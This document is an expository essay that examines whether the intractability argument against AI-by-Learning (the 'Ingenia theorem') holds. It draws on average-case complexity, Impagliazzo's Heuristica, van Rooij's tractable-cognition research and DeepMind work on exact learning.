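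These results rule out only certain methods of proof. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes what other methods have achieved. In 2021 Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then all of them have worst-case algorithms that take time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, this is about 2^100 steps instead of 2^1,000. Equivalently, if some problem in the hierarchy takes longer than this in the worst case, then some problem in it is hard on average, so the theorem partly converts worst-case hardness into average-case hardness.

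However, the premise of Hirahara's theorem is very strong. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposed returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, that satisfiability has no algorithm with running time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed ε above zero, where L is the length of the formula. An algorithm that takes $2^{L/\log L}$ steps would be slower than that, so it would not contradict the assumption. The assumption is therefore too weak to yield average-case hardness through Hirahara's theorem.

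Goldberg and colleagues prove that a full conversion for the hierarchy is equivalent to a reduction between two compression problems. In both, the task is to decide whether a string has a short program that prints it within t steps, or has no such program even under a longer time limit. The longer limit is a polynomial in t, such as t², in the easier problem, but only t plus a polynomial in the string's length n, such as n², in the harder one. If t is a million and n is 100, the longer limit could be a trillion steps in the easier problem and 1,010,000 in the harder one.

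Goldberg and colleagues also prove that the usual general-purpose arguments cannot establish this reduction. Many proofs in complexity theory would still work if every algorithm could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. They construct an oracle that allows an efficient algorithm for the easier problem but not for the harder one, so any proof of the reduction must use an argument that fails when algorithms can consult oracles.

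### Learning in Heuristica

The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo gave the name "Heuristica" to a possible world in which worst-case hardness in NP does not carry over to typical instances. Nobody has proved that our world is different. In Heuristica, every NP problem has an efficient algorithm that works on almost all instances from any samplable distribution. Some instances are still intractable, but no efficient process produces them with noticeable probability.

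The rare hard instances in such a world have large computational depth. For a string x, let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The computational depth of x is K^t(x) − K(x), which is large if x has a short description that takes very long to carry out. The slowest input in Li and Vitányi's proof can be such a string. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a theorem that a problem is easy on average exactly when some algorithm solves every instance in time exponential in its depth, apart from a polynomial factor, so shallow instances of such a problem are easy. The version of the theorem without unproved assumptions measures depth slightly differently.

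In Heuristica, an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest fast program that outputs any given string. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) uses this algorithm to build an efficient version of Solomonoff induction. It divides the past data into two parts and predicts the continuation of the later part with short, fast programs that can read the earlier part.

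Suppose an unknown program of s bits, which may toss coins, produces the data. If there are on the order of

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds of data, then in all but a fraction δ of them the learner's predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones. The running time is polynomial for any fixed δ. Each item may depend on earlier ones, and the guarantee holds for every efficient program that could have produced the data, not just for most of them.

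The same method learns every rule that a short, fast program can compute, on every samplable input distribution. If the rule and the sampler together take a million bits to describe and the permitted error is 0.1, the method needs about 10^8 examples, ignoring constants. The bound for earlier methods is about 10^26 examples.

The Ingenia theorem assumes only that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, which is true in Heuristica. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human behaviour is samplable and that a short, fast program reproduces it. If situations and behaviours alternate in the data, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner could predict a person's behaviour in almost every round. This would hold even though evolution took billions of years to produce the brain, because the number of rounds needed depends on the program's length, not the time taken to produce it.

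Both theorems can be true because AI-by-Learning limits the length of the learner's program, while the learner in Heuristica may need a much longer one. For example, the program might store all its training data, which would take 12.5 gigabytes for 10^8 examples of 1,000 bits each. So unless someone proves that Heuristica is impossible, an efficient learner for human behaviour could exist even if the Ingenia theorem's assumption is correct.

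Learning on every distribution could still be infeasible in Heuristica. In their earlier paper, Hirahara and Nanashima constructed an oracle that makes the whole polynomial hierarchy easy on average but leaves learning hard on some distributions. No efficient program can sample those distributions, so human data would not come from one of them.

### The role of cryptography

Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and therefore that we do not live in Heuristica. If they do exist, the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues provide some mixture of rules and inputs that an efficient program can generate and on which efficient learners fail on average. Conversely, Blanc and colleagues report that Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved in 1993 that without one-way functions, every class of efficient rules can be learned on average over such mixtures.

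Learning is therefore hard on average essentially if and only if one-way functions exist. Deriving this average-case hardness from P ≠ NP alone would also show that P ≠ NP is enough for secure encryption, which cryptographers have wanted to prove for decades.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains why the success of machine learning does not contradict the belief that one-way functions exist. The hardness results concern learners that must handle all efficient circuits, and nobody has shown that practical learning algorithms can do this or break standard encryption.

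### Disguising a hard problem as human data

The successful conversions rely on algebra. They use a random exponent or a random step to hide the original instance, then undo that change to recover its answer. The resulting instances follow a distribution we can write down exactly.

The reduction to human behaviour that Guerzhoy asks for would need a similar disguise. The procedure would have to produce realistic responses quickly without already having the solution, and a program that learned to imitate those responses would have to reveal the solution. Nobody has found such a procedure.

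## What can be said for demanding success in every case?

Without a reduction to realistic human data, defenders of the Ingenia theorem need some other reason to require a learner to succeed on every distribution. The 2024 paper and van Rooij's earlier research on models of the mind contain several. Another comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who want AI systems to reason correctly on every input.

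### Open-ended situations

Van Rooij and colleagues regard generality as a key property of human intelligence. A chess program works with a fixed board and a small set of rules, whereas a person can play chess, work out why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. They write that even a single capacity, such as language or reasoning, operates on a set of situations that is "in principle unbounded". A defender of demanding success in every case can therefore argue that anyone who limits the situations in advance is describing something like a chess program rather than a person.

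This is a good reason to let situations grow without limit in the formal problem. But an infinite set need not be arbitrary. For example, there are infinitely many logical formulas with two variables per clause, and one fast algorithm solves them all.

Handling many situations is also different from handling many distributions. All of one person's responses, across every situation, belong to one distribution D. The theorem requires the learner to handle other distributions too, including those of imaginary beings whose every response is the secret bit from one of Hirahara's vaults. Human versatility is no reason to include such beings. A defender could fairly add that, because people differ, a learner should cope with data from any individual or culture, but this would add only distributions of human responses.

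### Does inevitability need a guarantee?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a fast search procedure guaranteed to find it. They think the theorem rules out such a procedure.

However, a search procedure only has to work on the problem it is used for. Scheduling is NP-hard in general, but a head teacher can safely promise that next year's timetable will be ready by September. The promise relies on a method that has worked for that school, even if the method would fail on most other timetabling problems.

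Engineers also probably don't need to claim that AGI is inevitable. The 2024 paper reports that some AI companies say they are about to create AGI "whether we want to or not", but names none of them in that passage. Elsewhere it cites OpenAI and DeepMind for the weaker view that machine learning is the best route to AGI. A company can have good reason to try that route without a guarantee that it will work, if it thinks success is likely or merely possible.

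The argument works against anyone who claims mathematical certainty. But an outcome may be probable without being guaranteed, so the lack of a general method doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that human-like AI in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely.

### Naming the structure

A better argument for the defenders is that the burden of proof falls on their critics. Critics often say that human data are structured, but that explains little until someone identifies the structure and shows that it makes learning easier. Van Rooij has made the same demand of psychologists for much of her career.

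In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) discusses the idea that human cognitive capacities are limited to what a computer could do in a feasible time. Psychologists often describe a capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, for example from a scene to the objects in it. If the function is NP-hard but people seem to compute it within seconds, the description must be wrong in some way.

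What counts as feasible? The usual answer is polynomial time. In a doctoral dissertation, *Tractable cognition* (2003), van Rooij had already proposed a looser standard called fixed-parameter tractability. A problem meets it if some algorithm runs in time

$$g(k)\,n^c,$$

where n is the size of the input, k measures some particular feature of it, c is a constant, and g may grow very fast. If the time is $2^k n^2$, for instance, an input with n = 1,000 and k = 10 takes about a billion steps, or one second on a fast computer. With k = 1,000 it would be hopeless. So an NP-hard problem can be feasible even on large inputs, as long as k stays small. *Tractability and the computational mind* reports several cases in which people's abilities fit this standard but not the stricter one, and one case of social reasoning in which the apparent difficulty for people did not match the computational difficulty.

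A named restriction can also be tested. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal choosing which feeding sites to visit. The general problem is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal never considers more than five sites. The theory then predicts the animal's performance will break down when there are more than five.

### Which analogies are easy?

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy shows how easily intuition can pick the wrong structure. It holds that people understand an analogy by matching the relations in one situation to those in another. For example, an atom resembles the solar system because the nucleus attracts the electron as the sun attracts a planet. The theory represents each situation as a network whose nodes are objects, relations between objects, and relations between relations, such as one fact causing another.

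If both networks have n nodes, the number of ways to match some or all of the nodes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}^2 k!.$$

In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues calculate that there are 13,327 possible matches for six nodes, and more for 18 nodes than the number of seconds since the universe began. Finding the best match is NP-hard.

Other researchers had already guessed which analogies would be easy. A program that implemented the theory took longer to compare a composer with a general than to compare the atom with the solar system. Its designers suspected that the composer example was hard because the network representing it was flat, with few relations between relations. Another suggestion was that working memory keeps analogies manageable by limiting how many things each relation can connect.

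Van Rooij and colleagues proved that the problem stays intractable even when networks are not flat, and even when each relation connects only a few things. Their proofs rely on an unproved assumption similar to P ≠ NP. The problem does become tractable when the number of objects is small. The atom and the solar system have two objects each, while the composer and the general have six each. If objects can be left unmatched, there are seven ways to match two objects with two others, but 13,327 ways to match six with six.

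They also warn against identifying hard inputs by running a program, because a different program might be fast on the inputs where the first is slow. Likewise, if today's AI learners fail on some kind of human behaviour, that doesn't show that the behaviour is intractable to learn. Success is more informative, because if a learner finds a good rule quickly, the data it was given must have been learnable, even if nobody can name the structure it used.

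### A burden on both sides

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, apply the same standard to claims that a method works on all the "relevant" inputs. They accept restricting the inputs in principle, but warn that a theorist who can't say which inputs are relevant, and why, may be playing a "shell game".

The Ingenia theorem doesn't specify the human inputs either, which is a problem for defenders. Its D can be any distribution that meets a few general conditions. Defenders who require critics to describe human data before calling them learnable must also describe the data themselves before calling them unlearnable.

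Van Rooij's own method makes this problem worse. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) advises theorists who find that a function is intractable on unrestricted inputs to define the normal range of inputs and then check whether the function is tractable within it. Its example is a bird, which flies well in ordinary weather but can't cope with a storm whose winds shift in arbitrarily complex ways. To explain how birds fly, we have to describe the normal conditions as well as the bird.

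If we treat AI-by-Learning in the same way, its intractability over all distributions is a reason to restrict the distributions and analyse the problem again. The 2024 paper does not include that second analysis.

A defender could reply that AI-by-Learning differs from flight and analogy-making. We know that birds fly and that people make analogies, so a theory that implies these feats are intractable has to be wrong. Nobody has yet built a human-like mind from behavioural data, so we have no such reason to expect a tractable version of AI-by-Learning. This is a fair reason for critics not to assume that the restricted problem is easy, but it doesn't show that the problem is hard.

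So the burden of proof depends on what each person claims. Claiming that human behaviour as a whole is efficiently learnable requires a theorem or a working learner, and claiming that it is intractable requires a proof about human data. Guerzhoy claims neither, so he only has to find the gap in the existing proof to show that it is insufficient.

### Heuristics and "as if" explanations

Many cognitive scientists respond to intractability by saying that the mind uses heuristics, quick methods that usually give a good answer. Engineers might say the same about machine learning. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue that appealing to heuristics doesn't explain how anyone computes an intractable function.

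Suppose a theory describes a capacity as the function f, while the proposed heuristic computes a slightly different function. On inputs where the two functions differ, the theory and the heuristic predict different responses, so the heuristic can't be how people compute f.

If P ≠ NP, every fast heuristic for an NP-hard function disagrees with it on infinitely many inputs. If a fast heuristic were wrong on only finitely many inputs, we could store the correct answers for those inputs in a table and consult it first. That would give us a fast, exact method for computing the function, which P ≠ NP rules out.

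Fast methods often can't guarantee even a nearly right answer on every input. Suppose a problem's answer is a list of 100 true-or-false values, and a fast heuristic always gets at least 97 of them right. Only 166,751 lists are within three changes of its output, so if we can quickly recognise the best one, we can check them all and find the exact answer. Van Rooij and colleagues use this argument to show that for many NP-hard functions, no fast method can always stay within a fixed number of changes of the right answer. A fixed set of fast heuristics has the same limitation. If at least one were right on each input and we could quickly tell which, running them all would be a fast exact method.

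The 2014 paper considers a related defence by Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who hold that people need only behave as if they made the optimal calculations. A bird's wing is well designed although the bird knows no aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues examine five possible meanings of "as if", including that the calculations are unconscious and that evolution did them in advance. But intractability applies to every method of computing a function, conscious or not. And evolution can't have stored an answer for every sentence a person might hear, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited.

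These arguments are sound, but they concern how often a method fails over all inputs, not how often it fails in use. Infinitely many mistakes can still be extremely rare. For example, we can lengthen each instance of an NP-hard yes-or-no problem by adding zeros until its length is squared, so that a 10-bit instance becomes 100 bits, and make the answer "no" for every string that doesn't have this form. The new problem is still NP-hard, but a heuristic that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 2^10 of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits. If all these strings are equally likely, the chance of an error is at most 2^-90, which is too small to observe in practice.

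A psychologist who proposes f as a description of the mind has to explain how people compute f, while an engineer only needs a program that gives acceptable outputs on the inputs it will receive.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a heuristic may be exactly right on a restricted set of inputs, but they say it is then an exact method for an easier function rather than a heuristic. They suggest that this is the one harmless meaning of "as if", because within the normal range people behave just as they would if they computed f. A critic of the Ingenia theorem can accept this description and say a successful learner would be an exact method for the human distributions.

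The 2010 paper shows why restricting the inputs can matter more than lowering the standard for success. Satisfiability stays intractable even if an answer only has to be right with, say, 60 per cent probability on each formula. It becomes easy when each clause has at most two variables, even if every answer must be correct. The Ingenia theorem lowers the standard almost as far as possible but leaves the inputs nearly unrestricted.

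### Who finds the right inductive bias?

Finding a suitable inductive bias might be as hard as the original learning problem. Critics say that a learner with such a bias might succeed on human data, but someone or something has to find the bias first. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues, 2020) develops this argument for evolution.

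Three theories explain how people can choose good actions quickly. In one, people make the best use of limited computing resources. In another, they have a toolbox of simple heuristics, and in the third, the mind consists of many specialised modules. All three explain fast thinking by assuming that evolution has already supplied the right mental equipment.

To test this assumption, the paper defines the problem that evolution would have to solve. Evolution is given a set of situations, a set of possible actions, and a score between 0 and 1 for how well each action suits each situation. It must find a design of the permitted kind whose average score reaches a threshold. Under the toolbox theory, for example, the design must choose actions by simple rules that ignore most of the available information.

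This problem is NP-hard for all three theories. The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, a problem already known to be NP-hard. In an everyday version, a teacher has a list of trios of children who get on well and must choose trios from the list so that every child belongs to exactly one. The proof turns any such list into an environment in which finding a good enough design would also solve the teacher's problem.

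A mind that considers every possible action and picks the best needs only a short, fixed program, so evolution could produce it without a difficult search. But such a mind would take far too long to decide anything. Similarly, anyone can write a short learning program that tries every possible rule, but it would take an astronomical time to run. A fast learner avoids that work by starting with a bias, but finding the bias may also take a great deal of work.

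This is a good argument against taking for granted that evolution, or an engineer's insight, can supply the right bias. But it doesn't prove that the right bias is infeasible to find, because it has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem. Evolution would need a method for every combination of situations, actions and scores only if it had to adapt organisms to all of them, including environments built from lists of trios, but it adapted our ancestors to the environments they lived in. It also didn't have to reach a threshold fixed in advance, because natural selection keeps whatever works better than its rivals.

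Rich and colleagues anticipate the objection that evolution is random and has no goals. They reply that a random search can't solve intractable problems either. This is true when the search must succeed in every case, but it doesn't limit how well a search does in a favourable case. In their conclusion, they suggest that the world must be "friendly" to cognition, and perhaps to evolution, because it tends to present tasks that can be solved. They call this a direction for research and not yet an explanation.

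If the world's structure helped evolution find useful biases, it may help engineers too. Engineers also have some advantages over evolution, since they can reason about why a design failed and reuse a bias for many tasks once they have found it. A general preference for simple rules works on both tables of flight delays and photographs, which suggests that some useful biases are not very specific. It is still unknown whether any feasible search leads to a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole.

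### Being right on every input

The arguments so far come from people who doubt that engineers can build AGI. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), who work at Google DeepMind, want to build general AI systems but also demand success in every case. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, they argue that such systems must reason correctly on every well-formed input.

Their argument starts from a weakness in the usual definition of learning. In Valiant's model, the examples used for training and testing come from the same distribution. The developers of a general-purpose system don't know what its users will ask, so good average performance on the training distribution may tell them little. If they want a guarantee for whatever distribution turns up, they have to consider the worst one. For a learned rule h and a correct rule f, the worst error rate over all input distributions ρ is

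$$\sup_{\rho}\ \Pr_{x\sim\rho}[h(x)\neq f(x)]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } h=f \text{ everywhere,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a learner's rule is wrong on even one input, its highest error rate across all distributions is 1, because some distribution puts all its probability on that input. The learner must therefore find the correct rule exactly, which theorists call exact learning.

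Succeeding in every case can take an enormous number of random examples. Suppose an input has d bits, and read its left and right halves as two numbers. One rule outputs 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the other outputs 1 only if the left number is strictly greater. Both are halfspaces, which are easy to learn in Valiant's sense. They disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability $2^{-d/2}$ on uniformly random inputs. A learner can't tell which rule is correct until it sees an example with equal numbers, so it needs on the order of $2^{d/2}$ examples. With 100 bits, that is about 10^15.

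A learner might avoid this by favouring the correct rule from the start, but simple neural networks trained in the ordinary way don't. Swapping the two halves of every input and reversing every label turns the first rule into the second. Standard networks treat all input positions alike and both labels alike, so they favour neither rule. György and colleagues prove that such networks need about $2^{d/2}$ random examples even when the target is this one rule.

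The difficulty comes from choosing the examples at random. A teacher can tell the learner which of these two rules is right by including one pair of equal numbers. György and colleagues also prove that for any halfspace on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough to teach it to a learner that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. For 100 bits, that is at most 202 examples, though the teacher has to know the rule to choose them.

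In earlier experiments on simple logic problems, networks trained on problems generated in one way had failed on problems generated in another. György and colleagues also tried including the reasoning steps in the training data. Accuracy was then 100 per cent on problems generated in the same way as the training problems and 99.9 per cent on those generated in the other way. The second figure is very good by ordinary standards, but it still isn't exact.

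The accuracy needed depends on the task. In a system that checks a reactor's safety rules, one mistake in a thousand could be disastrous, and György and colleagues stress that even unlikely errors matter when they could cause a catastrophe. They make a good case for exactness where the rules are clear and anyone can check the answer. They exclude tasks such as recognising images or speech, where only data define the right answer. Most human behaviour is of this kind. People also make mistakes in deduction, so a program that reasoned perfectly would be less human-like in that respect.

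Exact learning also differs from the requirement in the Ingenia theorem. An exact learner must be right on every input, but only for one fixed rule, and György and colleagues point out that a learner that masters the single task of reasoning would be enough. In AI-by-Learning, a program is tested on the same distribution that supplied its examples and has to do only slightly better than chance, but the learner must achieve this for a vast range of rules. Even if a general AI system must reason correctly on every input, its developers don't need a method that could also learn the rules of Hirahara's vaults.
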